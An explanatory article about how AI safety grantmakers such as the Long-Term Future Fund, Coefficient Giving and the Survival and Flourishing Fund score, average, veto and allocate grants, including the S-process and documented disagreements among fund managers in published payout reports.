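# Disagreement among AI safety fund managers in published grant decisions

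## Who funds AI safety work and what they publish about their decisions

AI safety research tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, including human extinction. Much of the field consists of small nonprofits and individual researchers who depend on philanthropic grants. Grantmakers have very little to measure, because nobody can count the catastrophes that a year of research prevented. Charities that distribute malaria nets, by comparison, can estimate how many deaths they prevented. AI safety evaluators instead read an application, judge whether the project would make a catastrophe less likely, and recommend funding or rejecting it. Some funders publish their reasons for approving grants, and a few of these explanations also note that a colleague disagreed.

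Most of the usable record comes from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Manifund (2026), a platform for public grantmaking that keeps a digest of AI safety funders, puts 2025 giving at $409 million for Coefficient Giving, $35 million for SFF and $1.2 million for the LTFF. These are best guesses from public information, and the SFF figure covers everything it funded; *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) assigns about $29 million of it to AI. The LTFF has published by far the most explanation of its decisions per dollar, so despite its small size it features heavily in any account of how evaluators disagree.

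### The Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports the effective altruism movement. It is one of several funds that make up EA Funds. It specialised in small, early grants, such as a stipend for an independent researcher or funding for the first months of a new organisation. Lowe Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, counts more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000 each.

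A handful of fund managers, nearly all part-time, evaluated the applications and voted on them. This was partly by design. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund in its last years, explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that the fund wanted the judgement of people who spend most of their working hours on research, policy or running organisations. Such a fund should produce more disagreement than one staffed by professional grant officers, because its managers bring their own research opinions.

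The fund wrote a lot about its decisions in its early years. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), a payout report covering $875,150 for 21 grantees, says that the managers reached their allocation through "a mixture of independent voting and consensus discussion". EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019), which covers $415,697 for 13 grantees, says that, with a few exceptions, the manager most excited about a grant wrote its summary. That practice became less common as applications increased. Asya Bergal, who became chair in 2021, stopped requiring payout reports, moved the fund to a database of grants, and let some grants go entirely unpublished. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), by the spring of 2026 the fund had posted no grant updates since the first quarter of 2024.

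The managers then decided to close the fund. The EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) lists both the closure and the launch of a successor under 11 August 2026. Parikh's reasons are that full-time grantmaking leaves little room to develop deep views of a field, that the managers have other work they think matters more, and that the grants Parikh was often most excited about created legal trouble for CEA. About $2.8 million of the remaining money goes to existing applications and longtermist projects (those meant to improve the far future), and about $0.9 million goes to starting the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which Lundin heads.

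Little has changed since. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that the LTFF's managers intend to allocate the final balance in one last round in late 2026, so the LTFF's record is complete apart from that round. Lundin has promised quarterly reports with sample writeups, the first before the end of the year, but none seems to be out as of early December.

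### Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In announcing the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that it first funded AI safety in 2015 and had given over $4 billion across all causes on behalf of Tuna and Moskovitz. Its giving in 2025 passed $1 billion across all causes and donors, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

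Few people take part in any one decision at Open Philanthropy. An investigator, often the program officer for the area, develops a proposal with the grantee and writes the case for it. Senior leadership and the investigator then discuss it and decide. An outside partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, gives formal approval, but this step rarely changes the outcome. Open Philanthropy reports that over 99.5% of its more than 3,500 recommended grants went through, and that most of the others were dropped at the grantee's request.

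Helen Toner, who managed the grant process there, defends the small circle. A case that many people have to understand, Toner, in *Our Grantmaking So Far*, argues, cannot be as sophisticated as one that only a few have to understand. An update of March 2017 to the same post turns this into a formula, the "50/40/10 rule":

- For at least 50% of a program officer's grantmaking, senior staff must understand the case and agree with it.
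- For up to another 40%, senior staff need only find it easy to imagine agreeing if they knew more. They may remain unpersuaded.
- Up to 10% needs neither, subject to basic checks that the grant does not create risks for the organisation.

So as much as half of an officer's portfolio can consist of grants that senior staff do not find convincing. Open Philanthropy officially permits this disagreement, or at least lack of agreement, but very little of it reaches the public. The same update says that Open Philanthropy no longer writes in detail about every grant. Nearly all grants get a basic database entry, and longer texts go mainly to those that are larger, more controversial or more interesting to readers.

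### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds, mostly with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The totals in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* start at about $2 million for the last quarter of 2019 and add up to roughly $145 million, including the 2025 round.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has outside evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, judge applications. Under its "S-process", each recommender directs a share of the money according to the marginal values they state, without a joint vote. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists twelve recommenders, three of them anonymous. Six sat on a Main Track, three on a Freedom Track and three on a Fairness Track, and together they recommended $34.33 million. The announcement lists the amount recommended for each organisation from each track but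 gives no reasons.

Some organisations got far more from the Freedom Track than from the Main Track. PIBBSS, an AI safety research organisation, got $12,000 from the Main Track and $1,002,000 from the Freedom Track. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, got $46,000 from the Main Track and $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track.

The differences within these pairs probably reflect some disagreement about the projects, but they have other possible causes. Two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI and presumably could not direct money to it. A low figure can also mean that a recommender expected colleagues to cover the project and put the money elsewhere. The recommenders also talked to each other and adjusted their numbers during the round, so the final amounts are not twelve independent opinions. The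 Survival and Flourishing Fund does expect opinions to vary, and in its 2026 guidance it tells past applicants that a new round means different recommenders, who may think differently about the same application.

### How a disagreement gets into print

The clearest sign of disagreement is a split score, when two managers give the same application different scores. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) scored applications and funded those with a high enough average, so there must have been many split scores, but few became public.

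Grant writeups more often include a stated reservation, in which the author admits a doubt or mentions a colleague's. The LTFF's rule about authorship matters here because, if the most excited manager writes the summary, readers learn of any doubts from the person least inclined to share them. A writeup without reservations is therefore weak evidence that everybody agreed.

Sometimes a second manager also writes up a grant, which can happen for reasons other than disagreement. In *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a manager explains that an August 2019 grant to Stag Lynn received a second writeup because the first writer had some personal connection to Lynn and the fund wanted to include a more neutral assessment.

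A manager may also write that they recommended a grant in deference to others who rated it well, when they had no view of their own or even disagreed.

The remaining two forms stop a grant. In a veto, one evaluator blocks a grant the others would fund. In a refusal by the parent body, the evaluators agree, but the organisation that legally makes the grant says no. A refusal of this kind was possible at the LTFF from early on: *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) describes its list as recommendations to CEA, which still had to check each grant against its charitable objectives. Payout reports list only approved grants, so the public learns of a blocked one only if somebody chooses to mention it. Parikh describes coming, over time, to consider only what CEA could comfortably handle, which means some ideas were dropped before there was any refusal to record.

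In *Lightcone Commons*, Oliver Habryka (2026) advertises a new funding platform partly by saying that nobody there can veto a recommendation. This suggests that Habryka, a former LTFF manager, thinks vetoes matter.

### What evaluators can disagree about

In a hypothetical application, a physicist who has just finished a doctorate asks for $80,000 to spend a year building a tool that detects when a language model outputs a statement it internally represents as false. Two fund managers who read it might disagree about any of five things.

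- **Catastrophic-risk relevance:** If the tool worked, how much would it reduce the chance of a global catastrophe? One manager may think that deceptive models are the heart of the danger. The other may think that companies would ignore the tool's warnings.
- **Chance of success:** Can anyone build such a tool in a year?
- **The applicant:** Is this physicist able, reliable and honest enough to do it?
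- **Possible harm:** Might developers use the tool to train models that lie in ways it cannot detect?
- **Price:** Is the work worth $80,000, given what else the fund could buy?

A vote or a score combines several judgments, such as a project's relevance, its chance of success and the manager's opinion of the applicant, so it can completely hide a disagreement about one of them. Suppose one manager rates a project's relevance at 10 and its chance of success at 5%, while another rates them at 1 and 50%. If each multiplies the two numbers, both get a score of 0.5 and cast the same vote, despite a tenfold disagreement about relevance. Managers who agree about relevance may also vote differently because one of them has had a bad experience with the applicant.

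Funders also don't always look closely at relevance. Toner writes that when a person or organisation is strong enough, Open Philanthropy does not want to worry too much about whether the idea looks strong. That may well be a good policy, but a grant made this way shows more about the funder's view of the applicant than its view of the project. Coefficient Giving also says that when the goal is to make catastrophe less likely, formal cost-effectiveness estimates for single grants are less informative, and that it relies on intermediate goals, qualitative comparisons and rankings. Even a detailed writeup is therefore unlikely to include a number for relevance that could be compared with someone else's.

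### Inside view, outside view and deference

The first manager, who has worked on lie detectors for language models, thinks through the physicist's proposed method and expects it to break as soon as the topic of conversation changes. This is an inside view, based on the manager's own model of why the project would or would not work. The second manager knows little about the technique, but sees that a researcher with a good reputation has offered to supervise and that the physicist's last two projects turned out well. This is an outside view, based on indirect evidence such as track record and the endorsement of trusted people.

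The first manager might still expect the method to fail but vote yes because the supervisor is usually right about such things. This is deference against one's own inside view. It can be reasonable, and it probably happens often, because inside views take a lot of work to form. Parikh thinks grantmakers rarely have a deep model of any area without many years of prior experience in it. SFF builds deference into its process: Tallinn specifies how far to defer to each recommender, and the grant amounts depend partly on that.

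Deference makes agreement among fund managers harder to interpret. If one manager likes a project and three others support it because they trust that manager, the vote is four to nothing but reflects only one manager's opinion of the project. A unanimous grant may therefore rest on less independent judgement than a contested one.

If competent evaluators usually agree on how relevant an application is to catastrophic risk, it does not much matter which of them a fund recruits. People close to the LTFF behave as though it matters a great deal. Parikh chose not to give the fund's name to a new team, reasoning that its track record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people. Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, decided that its favourable assessment of the LTFF could not carry over to a successor with a new team and a different scope. However, both decisions could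 have as much to do with diligence or contacts as with views on risk. A better test would be for two people to rate the same application for relevance alone before discussing it, but none of these funders routinely publishes such ratings.

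## How scores and votes become a grant decision

Fund managers rate applications, usually with a single overall score, and a fund needs a rule for turning several managers' scores into a yes or a no. The same scores can lead to a grant under one rule and a rejection under another.

### The average and the threshold

In a 2023 post for the Long-Term Future Fund, Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh explained how the fund decided which grants to approve. One fund manager, the principal investigator, first weighed each application's benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could then add their own scores. If the average exceeded the funding threshold, the fund approved the grant. The fund received 878 applications in the year to March 2023 and funded 263 of them.

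The threshold was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 after that, as donations fell and applications improved. Zhang describes a common borderline applicant as a recent graduate of a strong university who shows some commitment and above-average ability, but whose research proposal doesn't excite the managers. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would score just above 2.0 and a bit below 2.5. The fund could therefore have approved such an application in October 2022 and rejected it with the same scores that December.

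Small differences in score mattered a lot because so many applications scored near the funding threshold. Zhang and Parikh estimated that a threshold of 2.5 would mean spending about $5 million in six months, and a threshold of 2.0 about $7.5 million. On those figures, about a third of the larger budget would go to applications that scored between 2.0 and 2.5.

The average also depended on who voted. If the principal investigator gives a grant a 4 and nobody else has time to score it, the average is 4 and the grant passes. If three colleagues had each added a 2, the average would have been 2.5, below a funding threshold of 2.9.

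The chair had some influence through choosing the principal investigator. In *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, the forum user weeatquince (2022) complained that the fund almost never backed new policy projects. Asya Bergal, then the chair, replied that Oliver Habryka was probably the manager most sceptical of policy work, and that he had been the primary evaluator for very few, if any, of the policy grants. An applicant's first score and the accompanying written case could therefore depend on which manager was assigned, which the applicant did not know.

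The first score probably influenced later ones. At the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which shares managers with the LTFF, the other managers read the principal investigator's assessment along with the application before scoring, according to the fund's *Our grantmaking process*. The ARM Fund uses the same scale and averaging as the LTFF, with a threshold likely to fall between 2.5 and 3.

### What a score means

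In principle, a zero meant that the grant would do no more good than burning the money. A negative score meant that the project would do harm on balance, even ignoring its cost. A score of 1 or 2 was therefore mildly favourable, but the fund would still reject the project because it had better uses for the money.

In practice the scores were rougher than this. Zhang and Parikh write that managers generally tried to judge how likely an application was to reach the threshold, rather than explicitly track its cost-effectiveness. They took less care scoring applications that were clearly above or below the threshold. Two managers who scored an application 3.8 and 4.6 might therefore disagree less than two who scored it 2.7 and 3.1. Even a complete set of LTFF scores would be a poor measure of how far apart the managers were on the best and worst applications.

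Managers also differed in how they scored grants they had doubts about. When one manager weakly suspected that a grant would do slight harm, they usually gave it a low positive score, well below the threshold, so that more confident colleagues could outvote them. Another manager gave such grants a negative score and, when unsure, offered to change or delete it if others felt strongly.

The manager with the first habit would give a zero to a project that seemed certain to be worthless, so a project that seemed slightly harmful could score higher.

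These habits can decide whether a grant is made. Suppose three managers give the physicist with the lie detector scores of 4, 4 and 3. A fourth manager thinks the tool might help developers train models that lie undetectably. The table shows the average score for four ways of recording this doubt.

| How the fourth manager votes | Average | Threshold 2.0 | Threshold 2.5 | Threshold 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
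| +1 | 3.0 | passes | passes | passes |
| −1 | 2.5 | passes | fails | fails |
| −1, later deleted | 3.67 | passes | passes | passes |
| −1, at half weight | 3.0 | passes | passes | passes |

If the fourth manager votes −1, the physicist's average is exactly 2.5, so the application fails at a threshold of 2.5 only because the average must exceed it. At a threshold of 2.9, it fails clearly. If the fourth manager withdraws the vote, the average is higher than with a polite +1, even though no manager has become more enthusiastic.

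As the last row shows, weighted voting could help by letting a manager record both a negative opinion and low confidence in it. The LTFF seems to have tried weighted voting briefly and then dropped it, though the manager who recalled this had forgotten why.

Giving a low positive score is considerate to a colleague, but it makes disagreement look smaller than it is. Someone reading the scores 4, 4, 3, +1 would see three supporters and a lukewarm fourth, when the fourth manager actually suspects that the grant would make things worse.

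### The veto

For the April 2019 round, the LTFF's managers put all the applications into a shared spreadsheet, with a column for each manager and for two advisers, and voted from −5 to +5. At first they voted mostly independently, and they abstained where they had a conflict of interest. They then held video calls about every application that at least one person liked. In separate one-to-one meetings, they argued about deeper questions, such as whether certain approaches could work and how much the fund should give to individuals. Many votes changed, and nearly every grant ended up with at least two fairly strong supporters.

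Some managers were unhappy with this process. One complaint was that it rewarded grants that everybody thought vaguely good and nobody felt strongly about. Partway through the month they switched to a second method, in which each manager proposed how to spend 15% of the budget and then 45% of it. Grants in the 15% category were mostly at that manager's discretion, though a colleague could veto them. The managers then added up the proposals in the 45% category until the money ran out. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) initially recommended $923,150 in grants that April, and 15% of that is about $138,000, enough for four grants of $30,000.

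The second method produced the same list as the first, except that it added one grant and dropped another. The comparison is a weak test of whether the choice of method matters, because the managers had already spent weeks persuading each other before they tried the second one.

By August 2019 any manager could veto any recommendation. The veto was described as part of how the fund handled conflicts of interest. The fund would not make a grant if one manager thought a colleague was too close to the applicant and no independent evidence supported the grant.

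The veto lasted at least three more years. In August 2022, Habryka told weeatquince that the LTFF generally funded a project if at least one manager was excited about it, with "a high bar" for vetoing a grant that somebody else was championing. Zhang had argued for more individual discretion before joining the fund, and Habryka thought this had helped make the approach part of the fund's decision-making.

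Neither Zhang and Parikh's 2023 description nor the ARM Fund's mentions a veto. The LTFF does not seem to have announced that it was abolishing the veto. The veto may have lapsed, or the managers may have kept it for cases too rare to need including in a short summary for donors.

Averaging scores gives a manager who strongly opposes a grant something close to a veto. With four scorers and a threshold of 2.9, a single −5 blocks a grant even if the other three managers give it a perfect 5, because the average is only 2.5. If supporters give a more typical 4, it takes eight of them to outweigh one −5. This is probably why the manager who used negative scores offered to delete them.

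People outside the fund could stop grants too. weeatquince reports that some applicants heard that the fund wanted to support them but an anonymous person had vetoed the grant. Bergal confirmed something similar, saying that the fund had turned projects down because of information or impressions from an individual whose identity it protected. Habryka added that the fund rarely consulted more than one or two experts, but that in biosecurity and policy a negative opinion from the expert would probably mean no grant. In those fields, an adviser without a vote may have had more power to block a grant than most managers did.

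### The S-process, step by step

SFF's S-process replaces the vote with a simulation, which is what the S stands for. It works roughly like this:

1. The funder chooses the recommenders, who read applications and make enquiries. They don't all have to look at every application.
2. For each application they assess, recommenders enter three things: the value of the first dollar, the last useful dollar (the point after which more money would do no good), and the curvature of the line between them.
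3. The recommenders read each other's notes, discuss the applications and adjust their numbers.
4. The funder reads the notes, watches recordings of the discussions, and describes each recommender in the same three ways, starting with how valuable it would be to let this person direct a first dollar.
5. A program hands out the money in virtual turns of $1,000. At each turn, the money goes to the recommender whom the funder currently values most, and from there to the application which that recommender currently values most. The program then updates all the values and starts the next turn.

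In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round Tallinn could also make some final adjustments to the amounts.

The simplest curve is a straight line. If *v* is the value of the first dollar, *L* the last useful dollar and *x* the money that the project has already received from anybody, then the next dollar is worth

*v* × (1 − *x*/*L*).

An extra dollar for a project that could use $80,000 and already has $40,000 is then worth half as much as the first dollar. Many projects don't behave like this, which is why there is a curvature setting. If the physicist needs a full year's salary to build anything, the last $10,000 may be worth nearly as much as the first, so the line should stay high and then drop steeply.

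Only the ratios between a recommender's values matter, so multiplying them all by ten doesn't change where the money goes. This avoids one problem with averaging, where a manager who scores everything generously raises every application's average.

Two invented applications could each use $80,000. One is for a summer school on AI safety, and all four evaluators, Ada, Ben, Carla and Dan, give it a 3. The other is for a public demonstration of an AI model breaking into computer systems. Ada and Ben give it a 5 and Carla a 4. Dan gives it −2, because he expects it to teach attackers more than it teaches politicians.

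The applications for the demonstration and the summer school both average 3.0, so both pass a threshold of 2.9. If each evaluator has a veto, Dan can block the demonstration, but nobody has a reason to block the summer school.

This example runs these opinions through the S-process, treating the scores as first-dollar values and the value curves as straight lines. Dan's −2 becomes a zero, because he can withhold money from a project but can't take away what others give it. If the funder trusts the four equally, they take turns directing money. With $8,000 each, Ada, Ben and Carla send all of theirs to the demonstration, and Dan sends all of his to the summer school. The demonstration gets $24,000 and the summer school $8,000, although their average scores are equal.

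The demonstration gets a smaller share of the total if there is more money to grant. As it receives more money, each additional dollar is worth less, and in the ninth round Carla values both projects equally, at 2.7. If she chooses the summer school from then on and each evaluator has $20,000 in total, the demonstration ends with $48,000 and the summer school with $32,000.

Dan could have scored his warning as −2, −5 or 0 here with the same result. He can stop the demonstration only by changing the mind of a colleague or the funder. Differences in how managers record doubts also matter much less, because a +1 and a −1 have the same effect if the doubter has better places to send the money.

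The S-process tends to fund what one evaluator most wants, as an even more lopsided case shows. A project with scores of 5, 0, 0 and 0 averages 1.25 and has no chance at the LTFF, but under the S-process its one supporter sends it money. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement*, the process is designed to generally favour projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund over projects that every recommender is excited to fund.

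The S-process also discourages exaggeration, because a recommender who inflates a project's value spends money on it that could have gone to something they like better. Under averaging, a manager who thinks a project deserves a 4 but expects colleagues to score it low has a reason to enter a 5, and loses nothing by doing so.

### Averages, vetoes and champions

The best argument for averaging scores is that some of the managers' errors cancel out. If each manager's score has an independent error of typical size 2, the average of four scores has an error of typical size 1. The benefit shrinks when managers share the same errors, as they will if three of them rely on the fourth's assessment. Studies of inter-rater reliability can estimate how large these errors are among expert evaluators.

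Averaging scores disadvantages unusual projects. The scale stops at 5, so a manager who thinks a project is a hundred times better than a typical grant can't show this in the score. Scores of 5, 2, 2 and 2 average 2.75, so the project falls below the 2.9 threshold however good the first manager's reasons are.

A champion is an evaluator who strongly favours a project that colleagues rate lower. People who want to give champions more power usually think that a few grants produce most of the value. If so, a fund should accept many failures to catch the rare success, which may look strange to most people at first. The ARM Fund gives the example of Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety. Its team first funded Miles through the LTFF, when other funders were sceptical of this kind of public communication, and considers the grant one of its better ones. A single success chosen by the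 people who funded it doesn't show how often champions are right.

A well-known argument against letting champions decide alone is the unilateralist's curse, a term from the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg. When any one of many people can take an action alone, it happens if the most optimistic of them thinks it is a good idea, and that person is often the one who has most overestimated its value.

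Suppose a project would do harm, and each evaluator independently has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. A single evaluator would fund it 10% of the time. If any of five evaluators can fund it alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With twelve evaluators, the number in SFF's 2025 round, the chance rises to 72%. A majority vote among the five would fund it less than 1% of the time.

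Real rounds are safer than this calculation suggests. The recommenders talk to each other, so Dan can explain his worry before Ada commits her money. Ada will also fund the demonstration only if she prefers it to everything else she could fund. But discussion helps only if one of the recommenders has noticed the problem, and it can also spread mistakes.

A veto protects against the curse but creates the opposite problem, because one evaluator's mistake can block a good project. If five evaluators each have a 10% chance of mistaking a good project for a harmful one, and any one can veto it, the fund loses that project 41% of the time. weeatquince made a similar point about policy grants, arguing that if different people veto different things, the fund's effective standard can be much higher than any one person's. With enough experts who disagree, almost every policy idea might fail. Habryka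 doubted that this happened much at the LTFF, because the bar for a veto was so high, but conceded that the fund probably asked more experts about policy grants than about others.

It seems sensible to let the rule depend on the kind of mistake. If Ada funds a summer school where nobody learns anything, the fund loses $80,000, but if she funds a demonstration that helps criminals, it harms other people and no later grant can undo that. Bergal defended consulting people who work in policy on similar grounds, arguing that a badly executed policy project can damage other policy projects, so the people who run those have a stake in the decision.

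At the LTFF, a manager who merely found a project unpromising could give it a low positive score, so that a colleague who strongly supported it could still get it funded. Managers could save strongly negative scores and vetoes for concerns about serious harm. This practice was informal and depended on managers knowing how their colleagues used the scores.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has put some averaging back into its system. Its 2025 round included a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated evaluator whose values were the equally weighted average of all the other recommenders' values. It directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of what SFF recommended in that round.

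The simulated average made a large difference to some organisations. FAR AI, a research nonprofit, received $676,000 from it and $243,000 from all twelve human recommenders. The Centre for the Governance of AI received $431,000 of its $756,000 from the simulated average. These may be organisations that many recommenders liked but few put first, which a champion-based system neglects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PIBBSS, which received over $1 million each from the Freedom Track, got nothing from the simulated average. The other recommenders didn't necessarily think badly of them, because every recommender would value another dollar to them less once the Freedom Track had given them so much.

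The LTFF will allocate most of its remaining money without the averaging rule. Under the plan in *Closing the LTFF*, the managers will direct up to three-quarters of the balance, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, which runs on the S-process. Evaluators rank projects by priority, and funders who want to support the same project split its cost according to how much each is giving away. Habryka and Parikh both plan to take part.

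## Dissent and reservations in the Long-Term Future Fund's payout reports

The LTFF did not publish its managers' scores, so outsiders know of their disagreements mostly from the writeups in its payout reports. Six of these reports, from April, August and November 2019, September 2020, May 2021 and March 2024, contain just under a hundred writeups. In seven writeups, the author mentions that fund managers disagreed about the grant. The fund published other reports, including one in April 2023, so the total across all its reports is at least seven.

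| Grant | Report | What the managers differed about |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Chambers, $36,635, to promote a journal format that reduces publication bias | August 2019 | Relevance, possible harm |
| Jess Whittlestone, $75,080, for research on AI policy | August 2019 | Relevance |
| Lynette Bye, $23,000, for productivity coaching | August 2019 | Chance of success |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, $75,000, for a research engineer | September 2020 | Relevance |
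| Gabriel Mukobi, $40,680, for a master's degree | March 2024 | Relevance or chance of success |
| Alignment Ecosystem Development, $99,330, for websites and other infrastructure | March 2024 | Price, chance of success, possible harm |
| Robert Miles, $121,575, for videos and outreach | March 2024 | Price |

The last column is partly interpretation, because the authors explained their own doubts better than they explained their colleagues' enthusiasm. Relevance to catastrophic risk comes up in about half the cases, usually alongside another issue.

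### The seven disagreements

Habryka wrote up the grants to Chambers, Whittlestone and Bye because he had more time to write, although one or more colleagues were keener on them than he was, as he explains in the August 2019 report from EA Funds. He thought the fund might not have made these grants if he had been the only person on the committee. The keenest manager usually wrote the summary, and if that had happened here, readers would probably not have learned of the three disagreements.

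Chambers, an academic at Cardiff University, wanted to spread Registered Reports, a format in which a journal decides whether to publish a study before the researchers collect their data. Habryka thought this would help somewhat with unreliable research in psychology and medicine. But Chambers wanted every clinical trial to use the format, which Habryka thought could leave clinical science worse off. Habryka also described the grant as a hedge, more valuable if global catastrophes turned out to be less likely and less immediate than he believed.

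Habryka guessed that his colleagues backed Whittlestone mainly because they trusted her judgement, while he was mostly judging her research. He found interesting ideas in her papers, but much of her subject matter didn't excite him. He also had no good way of telling in advance whether work meant to improve the public conversation about AI would succeed. Bye had posted about 60 testimonials for her coaching, but none contained anything negative, so Habryka thought they should hardly change his mind about whether it worked.

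The 2020 grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at UC Berkeley, comes closest to a plain disagreement about relevance. In the Long-Term Future Fund's September 2020 report, Habryka was sceptical of safety research that tries too hard to fit into mainstream machine learning, and he thought most of the other managers did not share this view. He had spoken to authors who cut their papers' most important contributions to AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) to get through peer review. Some had also added simulations whose results anybody could have predicted. Habryka saw about a 20% chance that he would change his mind about the value of future grants like this one. He warned readers not to infer much about the fund from this, because his colleagues supported the grant more firmly.

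By 2024 the managers were disagreeing more about whether a grant was good enough to fund over the alternatives. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describe the best-documented case, an application from Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED), a nonprofit that runs or helps with about 15 websites and other projects, many of them for people new to AI safety. The principal investigator strongly supported giving AED $99,330 for a year of this work, but two other managers examined the application in detail and weren't convinced that it met the fund's high bar.

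Habryka was excited about the grant, though not especially about any one project in the bundle. He had heard of many people AED had helped in various ways, and he expected good infrastructure work to look like that. Other managers thought AED might be doing too many things at once and questioned the quality of the results. They also worried that newcomers who discovered AI safety through these projects might think less of the whole field.

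The managers voted, and the grant passed. Zhang explains that the fund tended to approve grants when one manager was very excited and the others were more neutral. The two unconvinced managers weren't quite neutral, so either they gave the grant higher scores than their comments suggest or the fund applied this policy generously. Under the averaging rule, a 5 from the supporter and a 2 from each sceptic would have been enough to pass even the highest threshold.

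The other two disagreements from 2024 were milder. Some managers doubted the research directions Mukobi proposed, but they didn't think this mattered much for a grant meant to build skills. Zhang thought Miles's other outreach was unlikely to be as valuable as his videos. The principal investigator still considered it significantly better than the fund's marginal grants.

Many more writeups contain reservations that are the author's alone, and Habryka warned readers against adding his up. He had criticisms of almost every project the fund supported, because he compared them with ideal projects that nobody had proposed. He was still very positive about the August 2019 round as a whole, although he guessed it was about 25% less cost-effective than the previous one. A reservation in one of his writeups is therefore weak evidence that he came close to voting no.

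### Alex Turner and impact measures

The clearest case of a manager recommending research he didn't believe in comes from April 2019. Alex Turner, a third-year doctoral student in computer science, was supporting himself by teaching and asked for money so he could spend more time on AI alignment. He was working on impact measures, which are formulas for how much an AI system changes its surroundings. Designers could use a good one to limit a system's side effects, so that an AI told to make paperclips would make a few thousand rather than try to turn everything into paperclips.

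Habryka admired how Turner worked. Turner had read many mathematics textbooks and reviewed them in public, asked for feedback early, and started on important sub-problems before he had covered all the usual background. He had quickly come up with new ideas and recently collaborated with DeepMind's safety team.

Habryka thought much less of the research itself. He considered impact measures "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the core problems of alignment, and various other researchers he had spoken to agreed. He also saw some risk that the grant would draw attention away from better approaches and bring assumptions he found philosophically dubious into a small field.

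He recommended the $30,000 because other researchers whose judgement he trusted were excited about Turner's work. He wrote in the April 2019 report from EA Funds that without their enthusiasm he would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not such a large one. He wasn't spending enough time on alignment research to put much weight on his own view in this case, so he mostly deferred to theirs. He also asked readers not to take the grant as an endorsement of impact measures.

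A score would not have shown that Habryka was positive about the applicant, negative about relevance and somewhat worried about harm, or that he let other people's opinion of the research override his own.

Habryka deferred to researchers in the field and doesn't mention what his fellow managers thought, so this isn't evidence of a divided committee. The researchers disagreed, and Habryka went with the ones who were excited. He later gave a general argument that supports this choice when explaining a second $30,000 grant to Turner, from January 2020. He argued that a promising approach that many people doubt is usually worth more than one that everybody already accepts, because somebody else is less likely to pursue it. By then he was still sceptical of Turner's approach, but more open to it.

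In August 2019, Habryka wrote that he couldn't rely on the people working on biological risks because they kept so much of their reasoning secret. He worried about an information cascade, in which people share their beliefs but not their reasons, and everyone ends up believing something because everyone else does. He still recommended a $30,000 grant to David Manheim, who had worked with biorisk teams and now wanted to study how companies and states might behave as AI advances. Habryka wasn't excited about the project, and probably wouldn't have recommended the grant if Manheim hadn't had a record of explaining his thinking in public.

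Other managers deferred too. Asya Bergal relied largely on colleagues in physics and biorisk when she recommended $30,000 for a study of whether pulses of light could destroy viruses. In 2021 Evan Hubinger, a guest manager, recommended $3,273 for David Reber to build a demonstration of a cautious AI design, although he suspected the design's safety guarantees would fail in modern deep learning systems. Reber would be working with Michael Cohen, one of the researchers behind the design. Hubinger thought people with a record as good as Cohen's should have "a sort of tenure", so that funders support their ideas even when the funders are not convinced by them. In these reports, managers admit to deferring more often than to disagreeing with each other.

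### Alex Zhu's three grants

In the same round as Turner's grant, Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 each for Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo, together a little over a tenth of the round's money. All three were doing what Zhu calls deconfusion research, which tries to clarify basic concepts in AI safety. Kunapuli was studying how ecosystems stay robust when species mutate, hoping to learn how an AI system could explore safely. Srinivasan wanted a framework in which researchers could prove what a given AI system can and can't represent. They might then show, for example, that a Go-playing program can't represent a takeover. Girardo was drawing on type theory, category theory, geometry and neuroscience to work out the basic elements of hierarchical abstractions.

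In all three writeups, Zhu justifies the grant by saying that the research directions are promising and that Zhu learns a lot about AI safety from every conversation with the grantee. Girardo also had a recommendation from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher at MIRI. None of the writeups contains a reservation.

Zhu promised that MIRI researchers would assess all three grantees' work, but they could do so only after the fund had paid for it. Turner's supporters had given their opinion beforehand, and it changed the decision. Zhu cites no outside opinion of Kunapuli's or Srinivasan's research, so MIRI's assessment could affect only a second grant to either of them.

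Zhu had talked to all three and may well have been right about them. Early conceptual research is often hard to explain to outsiders. But donors can't check how much Zhu learned from those conversations, whereas anybody could read Turner's textbook reviews. Other managers probably supported these grants too, since nearly every grant in that round had at least two fairly strong supporters. The report doesn't include their reasons, so readers can't tell whether a second manager had looked closely at the research or trusted Zhu.

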